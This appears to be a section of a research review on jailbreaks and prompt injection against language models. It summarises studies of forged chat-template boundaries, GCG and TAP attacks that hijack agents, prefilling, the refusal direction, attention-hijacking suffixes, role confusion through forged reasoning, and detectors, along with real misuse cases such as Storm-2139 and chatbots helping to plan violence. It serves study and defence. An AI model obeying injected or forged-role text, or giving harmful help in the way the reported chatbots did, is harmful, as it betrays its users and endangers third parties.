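Attackers can also write special strings without any search, by imitating the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that an application assembles a model's input with a chat template (unrelated to jailbreak templates). The chat template puts reserved tokens around each message to show whether it came from the system, the user, a tool or the assistant.

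Nothing else separates the messages, so an attacker can write text that seems to end one message and begin another. A fake system message appears to carry the operator's authority, which is useful for hijacking. A fake assistant message can make the model appear to have already agreed to a forbidden request, which serves the same purpose as the opening that GCG is designed to produce.

The application can block exact copies of the reserved tokens by treating them as ordinary characters when they appear in outside text. Imitations are harder to block because they can consist of ordinary words and punctuation. The delimiters in Perez and Ribeiro's attacks on GPT-3 had no official meaning, yet they made the attacks more successful.

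Newer models differ in how vulnerable they are. Hofer and colleagues had a language model write injections for AI agents, many of which used fake boundaries or posed as system alerts. Such injections often worked at the first attempt on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but mostly failed on GPT-5, which tended to carry on with the user's task. This may be because OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by their source, though GPT-5 is also far more capable.

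### Automated attacks on agents

Hofer and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether methods for automating jailbreaks also work for prompt injection. They tested GCG and TAP in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent with access to email, a bank account, travel bookings and workplace chat. Each of their 80 test cases paired a task from the user with one from the attacker. All the attacks were indirect injections. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's task, which the researchers confirmed by checking the state of the simulated accounts.

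Both methods had to be adapted. For GCG, the researchers kept the attacker's instruction fixed and searched for 15 tokens to put before it and 15 to put after it. The tokens were meant to make the agent's response open with a sentence saying it would do what the attacker wanted. For TAP, GPT-5 wrote the injections and the smaller GPT-5-mini scored the agent's responses.

| Method | Success rate on Qwen3-4B | Success rate on GPT-5 |
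|---|---|---|
| GCG, one string per case | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Under 1% |
| TAP, one injection per case | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

The GCG figures for GPT-5 come from strings made on open models, because GPT-5's weights are secret. TAP could query GPT-5 directly. Its success rate was low on a single attempt, but with four independent attempts, universal TAP succeeded at least once in 30 per cent of the cases. None of those successes came from the travel cases, which the researchers had left out when they developed the universal injections.

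Jailbreaking methods work for hijacking, but they succeed less often than in jailbreak research, where rates above 80 per cent are common. Hofer and colleagues think this is because an agent has to call the right tool with the right details, while a jailbroken chatbot only has to produce text. Many attacks on GPT-5 also failed because it asked a clarifying question instead of acting.

One result casts doubt on the value of gradients. A version of GCG that chose its candidate swaps at random, but still kept the best one it tested, succeeded about 33 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25 per cent for ordinary GCG. The comparison covered only one model and two of the four domains, but it suggests that GCG's success comes mostly from testing the candidates. An attacker using random swaps would still need to know the probability of the target opening, which an ordinary chat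 window doesn't show.

TAP was also faster, taking about 2.4 hours per run to develop a universal injection, compared with 21.9 hours for GCG. But TAP depends heavily on the model that writes the attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote them, universal TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2 to 10.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to help, and sometimes wrote injections that warned the agent not to trust them.

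### Strings against newer models

Hofer and colleagues also tried their Qwen3-4B strings on seven other models, using 20 cases where the strings had worked on the original. The universal strings succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0 per cent on Qwen3-32B and 29.6 per cent on the much larger Qwen3-235B. The rate was less than 2 per cent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

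Strings transferred within the Qwen family, but Meade and colleagues found no transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. The Qwen test may have been easier, because it used only cases where the original attack had worked and didn't require the model to produce forbidden content. The failures on commercial models are also limited evidence, because those models date from 2025 and all the strings came from one small model, whereas Zou and colleagues had combined up to four. Hofer and colleagues also cite AutoInject (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to generate suffixes and reportedly achieves high success rates on several leading commercial models. The results are therefore evidence against moving GCG strings from a small model to a big one, but not against suffixes in general.

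Direct search still works on some open models. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran GCG for 150 steps on each of 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from HarmBench. It succeeded on 54 per cent of the AdvBench requests and 44 per cent of the HarmBench ones against a model built from Llama 2 7B, and on 28 per cent of both against a model built from Llama 3 8B. Both models were old by 2026, and the search was short. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker who has a model's weights can also fine-tune the safety training away, which makes a string unnecessary. Direct search on open models is therefore useful mainly for studying the weakness or making strings to use on other models.

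A failed GCG search is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports that ordinary GCG found no working universal suffix for a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist prompt injection, while a stronger variant found suffixes that worked 75.3 per cent of the time on the first attempt.

*FlipJev* (2026) uses suffixes similar to the triggers of 2019. It attacks models that read a document and give a fixed type of answer, such as true or false. The search needed only black-box access and tried up to 5,000 candidates for each of nine datasets. The suffixes changed the model's decision on 114 of 264 new documents, while a neutral note changed none. None of the suffixes is a command, and eight of the nine contain "no" or "false", which are similar to the word "nobody" that pushed the 2019 model towards "contradiction". The model still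 answers the question about the document, but its answer changes, so this is neither a jailbreak nor a hijacking.

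## Why does safety training give way?

Researchers have several explanations for why safety training fails, but none covers every jailbreak. The oldest concern how developers train models. Later ones come from studies of models' internals, which suggest that refusals in many open models depend heavily on the first few words of the answer and on a small part of the model's internal state.

Some of the evidence for these explanations is causal, because researchers changed something and saw whether the outcome changed. Other evidence is correlational and shows only that two things occur together.

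### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations in 2023. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set the first two objectives against the third. For example, a user can forbid the model to apologise or use words common in refusals. Following this instruction makes a refusal less likely, and once the model has begun an answer, its pretraining makes it likely to finish.

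The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can gain an ability without learning to refuse harmful requests that use it. The main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, but its safety training probably didn't include harmful requests written in it.

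To test these ideas, they tried 30 methods, including the plain request as a control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests based on red teaming that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to make their models safer. They also tried versions of some attacks with one feature changed. The table gives the share of requests that received an on-topic answer.

| What the prompt asks for | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
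|---|---|---|
| An opening that makes refusal unlikely | 22% | 0% |
| The opening "Hello!" instead | 6% | 0% |
| An answer without the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The reverse, with apologies encouraged | 0% | 0% |
| An answer in Base64 to a request in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| An ordinary answer to a request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| An answer in Base64 to an ordinary request | 6% | 3% |

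These comparisons are causal evidence that specific features of a prompt matter, although the 22 per cent figure represents only seven requests. They are weaker evidence of why those features matter, because Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect either company's training data or models. The researchers describe their confirmation as indirect.

Combining the two ideas worked much better. The strongest combination succeeded on 94 per cent of the requests to GPT-4 and 81 per cent of those to Claude, with similar results on the larger set of 317 requests. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack succeeded on each model. Claude fully resisted AIM, a role-play template that worked 75 per cent of the time on GPT-4, but it also refused a harmless request placed inside the template. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse that kind of role-play, but that training didn't address the other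 attacks.

Wei and colleagues argue that making models bigger would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what the model is trained to do. OpenAI's published method for training InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, rewards answers that people prefer but penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained version. Training therefore has to balance safety against continuing text plausibly, whatever the model's size.

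Scale can make mismatched generalisation worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the Base64 attack, which succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 understood it well enough to be vulnerable. The researchers conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read Base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it. This is a good argument against relying on scale alone, but better safety training could still help. Developers can cover a new language or code once they know about it, as Li and colleagues showed by fine-tuning on translated questions.

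Combinations of jailbreaking techniques are harder for safety training to cover than single techniques because there are so many possible combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model can resist several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is too unlike anything in its safety training.

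Together, the two explanations fit most templates and disguises, partly because they are so broad. Role-play, for example, could be an instruction that competes with safety or a kind of text that safety training didn't cover. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats both explanations as hypotheses. Neither explains why one meaningless string works when a similar one fails.

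### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

In the study, Llama 2 7B chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then gave pretrained models with no safety training a similar opening and let them continue the response. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama 2 7B, and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma 7B. Safety training could therefore make a model appear safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal.

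To see whether training had taken this shortcut, they compared each model before and after safety training as it processed the same harmful answers. At each position k, they measured

D_KL(p_after(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ p_before(· | x, y₍<k₎))

where x is the request and y₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before position k. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

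As a simplified example, suppose a model starts its answer to the forbidden cake request with "Sure" with a probability of 0.5, and then gives the rest of the answer with a probability of 0.8. The whole answer has a probability of 0.4. If safety training cuts the probability of "Sure" to 0.0001 and changes nothing else, the whole answer's probability falls to 0.00008. But an attacker who can supply "Sure" still gets the rest with a probability of 0.8.

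Prefilling means supplying the start of the model's answer. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B chat continued harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time. This is causal evidence that the opening affects whether the rest of the answer is harmful, and it helps explain why GCG can succeed by targeting only an opening that agrees to the request.

They trace the problem to the training examples. People don't normally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. When a model learns from feedback on its own answers, it also gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening, because it soon learns to refuse from the first word.

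To fix this, they trained the model on such unnatural examples. They made 256 sets, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In about half of the training cases, the model had to switch to the refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. In the rest, it had to refuse from the start. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless instructions in the training.

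| Attack on Llama 2 7B chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changing the text-generation settings, on the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of ordinary usefulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra examples of ordinary refusals rather than the recovery examples. GCG kept much of its effect, so a suffix probably does more than get the model past the first few words of its response.

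Developers can make safety training deeper in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppressed harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. The staged method also made models more resistant to prefilling. Shallow refusals therefore seem to result from common training methods and to be avoidable.

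Qi and colleagues' direct evidence comes from small Llama and Gemma models. It explains attacks that control the opening of an answer, but not why a model fails to recognise a disguised request. A provider can also stop customers from prefilling answers, as Anthropic did with its Claude 4.6 models (Willison, 2026).

A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it internally as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly when the marker came later in the answer, but the model didn't normally act on this information.

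### The refusal direction

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. If we treat these numbers as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction is a particular way they can change together.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and found one direction in each model that largely controlled whether it refused.

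Erasing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it while they processed harmless instructions made them refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it had not simply broken them.

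This is strong causal evidence about refusal in those 13 models. It is less direct evidence about jailbreaks, since the researchers altered the models' internals and a jailbreak changes only the input. To link the two, they added one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B chat. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. This supports the idea that jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, but the test covered only one suffix on one very small model.

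Arditi and colleagues don't know whether the direction stands for refusal or for something related, such as danger. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarises later work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks may stop a model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful, which would fit the result from *Any-Depth Alignment*.

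A single direction also doesn't fully explain refusal in general. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 groups of prompts, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions and requests for things a model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different groups typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But adding any of them had much the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

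Erasing a direction had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals in three open models, those refusals mostly disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete or unsupported requests. These results leave most of the original finding intact for safety refusals, which are the ones that matter for jailbreaks.

The answer format can also affect refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the refusal direction to study Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and links suppressed refusal to requiring a multiple-choice letter as the answer. This could be one reason templates prescribe a format.

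### How suffixes capture attention

Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* finds that GCG suffixes work mainly by dominating the information that reaches the last few tokens before the answer, which mark the start of the assistant's turn.

The researchers measured a suffix's dominance in each layer as

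D = ⟨Y_suffix, Y_total⟩ / ‖Y_total‖²

where Y_total is the attention output at the last token before the answer, and Y_suffix is the part that comes from the suffix. The scores for all parts of the input add up to 1. If the suffix scores 0.9, everything else, including the harmful request, contributes only 0.1. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other kinds of suffix they tested, and the request's contribution almost disappeared in many layers.

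To test whether attention from the suffix to the final tokens mattered, researchers blocked it in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Nearly all of them then failed. Blocking it also defeated most attacks when the researchers had prefilled the model's response with an agreeable opening, so the suffix did more than produce that opening. In the reverse test, they copied the attention outputs at the final tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks with the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

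Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate the model's attention more. When the researchers encouraged this dominance during the search for suffixes, some became up to five times as universal. Suppressing it in the model at least halved the attack's success. These interventions make a causal link more likely.

Arditi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 1.8B. The eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful instruction, but the suffix drew their attention away. The suffix therefore plausibly weakens the request's influence, which reduces the refusal signal and leads the model to comply. The evidence for each step comes from small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

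This account explains GCG suffixes much better than it explains templates. In the same comparison, a handwritten instruction to comply had much lower dominance than the GCG suffixes, even though such instructions can also jailbreak models.

### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

If a jailbreak leaves traces in a model's activations, the model's operator may be able to detect it before the answer begins. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless prompts at each layer. Harmless prompts tend to stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers.

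MTK was tested on four models and ten kinds of attack. On Llama 2 7B, it detected 95 per cent of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2 per cent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. On Vicuna-7B, it detected 85 per cent of attacks designed to evade it.

HiddenDetect, an earlier detector that flags prompts whose activations resemble the refusal direction, did far worse against such attacks. Zhang and colleagues modified GCG to reduce that resemblance, and the resulting attacks both jailbroke Vicuna-7B and escaped detection 90 per cent of the time. The weakness seems almost inherent in the method, because an attack that suppresses refusal also removes the signal the detector uses.

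Even MTK's error rates could be a problem in practice. The tests used equal numbers of harmless prompts and jailbreaks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a detector with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would flag about 50 harmless prompts for every jailbreak it caught. An operator would probably need a second check before blocking a flagged prompt.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produced different activations in eight open models. They caution that a layer where the two are easy to separate doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak. Some of their models had no safety training, so the differences may partly reflect the unusual wording of jailbreaks.

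They also tried skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signals in a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been disabled. This blocked 78 per cent of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94 per cent of harmless prompts. It could be useful as a defence, but it can't show how a jailbreak overcomes refusal, because this model had no working refusals.

### Role confusion

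A model also has to keep track of who wrote each part of its input. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer this more from how the text sounds than from the markers that label its source. They call the resulting mistakes role confusion.

They tested this on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attack put forged reasoning in the user's message, written to resemble the model's own. This text gave a reason for allowing the request, and the reason could be as absurd as the colour of the user's shirt.

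On 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and between 17 and 52 per cent of the time against three versions of GPT-5. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time, although the figures for standard jailbreaks came from OpenAI's own reports. Absurd reasons (60 per cent) worked about as well as plausible ones (63 per cent).

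The researchers then had another model reword the forged reasoning, keeping its argument but removing the characteristic style. The average success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent, which is causal evidence that the wording matters. Since absurd arguments worked too, the original text probably didn't succeed by being persuasive.

To study what happened inside the models, Ye and colleagues put identical passages of web text inside the markers for each of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They tested it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The probe assigned text from the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning, and the average was still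 85 per cent after they labelled that text as the user's.

The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would succeed. Across 626 attempts with the original and reworded text, attacks succeeded 9 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest scores for resembling reasoning and 90 per cent of the time in the group with the highest. This part of the evidence is correlational, because the researchers changed the wording without directly changing the model's internal representation of the role. They probed four open models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, so their evidence about GPT-5 comes only from its behaviour.

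### Do hijacks have the same cause?

Ye and colleagues also tested role confusion in hijacking attacks. They asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. A fake user command worked 26 per cent of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2 per cent of the time on five other models. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model.

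In another test, the researchers kept the malicious command the same and varied how the web page described its source. Some versions simply said that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 per cent when the probe rated the command least like user text to 70 per cent when it rated the command most like user text. Jailbreaks and hijacks can therefore both work because low-ranking text gains the authority of the role it imitates.

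Role confusion explains only some jailbreaks, though. When a user asks for forbidden content in Base64, the model may correctly identify the speaker as the user and still fail to refuse. Ye and colleagues limit their claim to jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted role. The claim might extend to templates that claim special authority, or to the invented dialogues in many-shot jailbreaking, but they didn't test those.

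Failed refusals are also a poor explanation for many hijacks. An assistant with a working refusal mechanism could still obey an outsider's emailed instruction to forward the sales figures, because it mistakes the instruction for the user's.

The two explanations that Wei and colleagues gave in 2023 apply more easily to both kinds of attack. Training a model to follow instructions can conflict with training it to ignore instructions from web pages, and no set of examples can include every way of disguising a command. But they tested only jailbreaks, so applying their explanations to hijacking is an analogy.

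Ye and colleagues think current models resist hijacking mostly by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking who wrote the text. If so, more training on known attacks would help only until attackers found new wording. The training could also make a model treat a legitimate request, such as a user's own instruction to upload a file, as an attack.

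## What prohibited content do jailbreaks produce in practice?

In tests, jailbreaks have made language models produce every main kind of prohibited content, from pornography to malware. Documented misuse covers a narrower range. In the best-recorded case, a network of people evaded safeguards to make sexual and hateful images. Published accounts of scams and violent attacks often don't mention a jailbreak.

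### Sexual content

Providers treat sexual content very differently depending on whether it is lawful writing about adults, an intimate image of a real person who didn't consent, or material involving children.

The strictest rules concern child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, forbid this material, whether or not AI made any part of it, and the company reports apparent cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. thezvi explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the model must not transform such material either, for example by translating or summarising text that a user supplies. The same version of the Spec allowed erotica and gore in suitable contexts.

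OpenAI has loosened its rules on adult material. Its early 2023 policy prohibited sexual output. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes a later Model Spec under which "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited", and Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that the company planned an "adult mode" for early 2026. The November 2026 policy forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and exposing minors to sexual material, but it has no general rule against sexual writing for adults.

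An earlier Anthropic policy banned pornographic content, including descriptions of sexual acts meant for gratification, and erotic chats. A sexually explicit story about two adults would have broken that policy, but OpenAI's current policy doesn't prohibit such content. If ChatGPT refuses to write the story and a user gets it with a role-play template, the user still breaks OpenAI's separate rule against circumventing its safeguards.

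### Hate and harassment

OpenAI's usage policy forbids threats, harassment, defamation and hate-based violence, but has no separate ban on hate speech. The Model Spec partly covers this with an instruction to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups. Anthropic's earlier policy explicitly forbade users to encourage hate speech that could harm people because of attributes such as race.

Microsoft has a third set of rules. In a lawsuit described below, it treated sexually explicit, misogynistic and hateful images as breaches of its terms. The case involved its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, so the same model can be subject to two companies' rules.

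| Content | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, earlier policy | Microsoft, in its lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit material about consenting adults | No general ban | Banned | Treated as a breach |
| Intimate images of real people without consent | Banned | Covered by the ban on pornographic content | Treated as a breach |
| Hate | Harassment and hate-based violence banned | Encouraging hate speech banned if it could cause harm | Hateful and misogynistic images treated as a breach |

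A provider's rules can also vary by customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor restrictions for some governments, and OpenAI grants exceptions to approved partners.

### Violence, fraud, malware and weapons

OpenAI forbids using its services for terrorism, fraud or malicious hacking, or for developing, obtaining or using weapons, whether conventional, chemical, biological or nuclear. The main concern in these categories is usually what someone does with the output, rather than the text itself.

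The user's circumstances can therefore decide whether a request is acceptable. In 2025 Anthropic added to its policy a section on breaking into computers, networks and infrastructure, but it still supports looking for security holes with the system owner's consent. The same code could serve either purpose, so a user who falsely claims consent poses the same problem as the thief in OpenAI's shopkeeper example.

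### Success rates by category

Shen and colleagues tested their templates on 13 categories from OpenAI's policy at the time, leaving out child sexual abuse, and used 30 questions in each. The table compares plain questions with the same questions inside jailbreak templates for the six categories most relevant here. The last two columns are simple averages of the published rates for six models.

| Category | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, jailbreak | Six models, plain | Six models, jailbreak |
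|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 79% | 85% | 77% | 76% |
| Fraud | 9% | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| Malware | 7% | 57% | 41% | 64% |
| Physical harm | 12% | 47% | 32% | 59% |
| Hate speech | 24% | 51% | 37% | 58% |
| Illegal activity | 1% | 54% | 19% | 55% |

Pornography was the easiest of these to obtain, but the models mostly answered questions about it without a jailbreak too. On Google's PaLM-2, the jailbreak templates even lowered the success rate from 69 to 45 per cent. They made far more difference for fraud, malware and illegal activity.

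Averaged over the six models, jailbreaks succeeded less often for hate speech than for malware or fraud, which doesn't fit the idea that offensive text is easier to elicit than technical help. GPT-4 answered more hate-speech questions than malware questions when they were asked plainly, but the order reversed when the questions were put inside jailbreak templates. The averages include Dolly, an open model that resisted almost nothing, so the differences between GPT-4's rates are more informative about a model with safety training.

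The highest rate in the study was for political lobbying, at 86 per cent. This is even weaker evidence that jailbreaking works than the figure for pornography, because GPT-3.5 answered 97 per cent of the lobbying questions when asked plainly and only 90 per cent when they were placed inside templates. In one case, it would have written campaign emails if asked directly, but it declined after a template gave it a sexual persona, replying that its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires".

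The order of categories also changes from study to study. Liu and colleagues found that illegal activities, fraud and adult content were the easiest to jailbreak, but illegal activity had the lowest jailbreak rate of the six categories in the table above. A category may look easy because a team's questions about it were mild. Adult content ranks high in both studies, which makes that result a little more reliable, though both studies tested models from 2023.

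Categories are also hard to compare because a racist insult can do harm as soon as the model writes it, while malware has to work. Shen and colleagues counted an answer about building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, as a success only if it gave specific steps. But specific steps can still be wrong, so a 57 per cent success rate for malware doesn't mean that 57 per cent of the answers would have helped a criminal.

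Later tests have accounted for differences between policies by giving some categories less weight. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* describes a test in which ten full-time red teamers wrote 1,000 prompts, nearly all deliberate attempts to get harmful answers. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, sorted the answers into three levels of harm. Hate speech could count as "high harm", but sexualised content and graphic violence never could, because providers have different policies on them. A companion app, for instance, might allow sexual role-play that would be unsuitable elsewhere.

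Scale AI ranked models only by their high-harm answers, though it also published a broader figure. A model that wrote erotica for anyone could therefore rank as high as one that always refused. This method is reasonable for comparing companies with different rules, but readers can't use the ranking to find out how often a model breaks its own provider's rules on sexual content. Scale AI had retired the test by January 2025.

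### The Storm-2139 network

The clearest documented case of deliberate evasion involves an image generator, though users controlled it with written prompts. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody had stolen a customer's access key and was using it to make sexualised images of celebrities. Microsoft revoked the key, but more stolen keys, which customers had left exposed in public, soon appeared on an anonymous message board known for hateful material.

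Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network the company calls Storm-2139. Creators built tools for abusing AI services, providers adapted and supplied them, often with several levels of payment, and users used them to make images. According to Microsoft's court filings, the users produced thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of colour, many of them sexually explicit, violent, misogynistic or hateful.

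In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. After the filings became public in January, members of the network blamed one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online. The following month Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. By May 2025 it was alleging that six people had built the tools and another ten had used them, and it was referring others to the police in several countries. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on laws covering computer fraud, copyright and trademarks.

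These are allegations in a civil case, and most of the evidence about the network comes from Microsoft, which is suing it. The case still establishes more than a laboratory test could, because Microsoft found images of actual victims. Investigators traced many of these images with the help of provenance data that Microsoft attaches to its AI images. Text copied from a chatbot usually carries no such data, so a similar trade in forbidden text would be harder to trace.

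Jailbreaking was only one part of the scheme. Investigators say the network first gained access to other people's accounts, and users then entered thousands of prompts meant to defeat the safeguards. Closing an account, an ordinary penalty for misuse, was less effective here because it would have punished the customer whose key had been stolen. Microsoft says it has since blocked the bypasses and strengthened its safeguards.

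### Scams and covert campaigns

AI companies also publish reports on misuse they have detected. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers two scams that the company traced to Cambodia.

The first was a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Its operators used ChatGPT to write advertisements and emotionally manipulative messages, and a chatbot to play a flirtatious receptionist. They then pressed victims to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI estimates that the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

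The second targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers and US law enforcement, and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They got ChatGPT to make false credentials, including a membership card for the New York State Bar Association, but mostly used it to translate messages.

OpenAI's account of these two scams mentions no jailbreak. This is plausible, because a request to translate a friendly message or write an advertisement looks innocent unless the model knows what it is for. The safety policy forbids the fraud, but much of the text that makes up the fraud would be acceptable from anyone else. (Some of the scammers were hardly secretive. When asking for tax advice, at least one gave their occupation as "scammer".)

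A user who is refused may also go elsewhere. The report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, which the model refused to give. The user later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Those progress reports also described a much wider effort that used other AI models, especially Chinese ones running on the operators' own machines.

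OpenAI couldn't verify how much the scammers earned. Its evidence, including the figure of thousands of dollars a day in the dating case, came mainly from what they typed into ChatGPT. In another operation, linked to the Russian network Rybar, some AI-written social media posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

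In June, a federal judge in New York granted Google's request to bar an alleged Chinese cybercrime group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams (Varona, 2026, *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*).

### Ten chatbots and fairly direct requests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, worked with CNN to test whether chatbots would help plan violence. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tried ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent.

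Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a test in which each conversation had two messages suggesting that the user might have violence in mind, followed by two requests for help. In one example, the user said he was sick of bullies and asked about famous school shooters, then asked for a map of a particular school and somewhere to buy a gun. The test collected 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot.

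This is almost the reverse of a jailbreak, because the earlier messages made ordinary-looking requests seem dangerous. Many people have a good reason to want a map of a school, so the model had to connect that request with the rest of the conversation. Other answers were harder to excuse. For example, after a user had expressed hatred of Jews, ChatGPT compared the injuries from different kinds of shrapnel.

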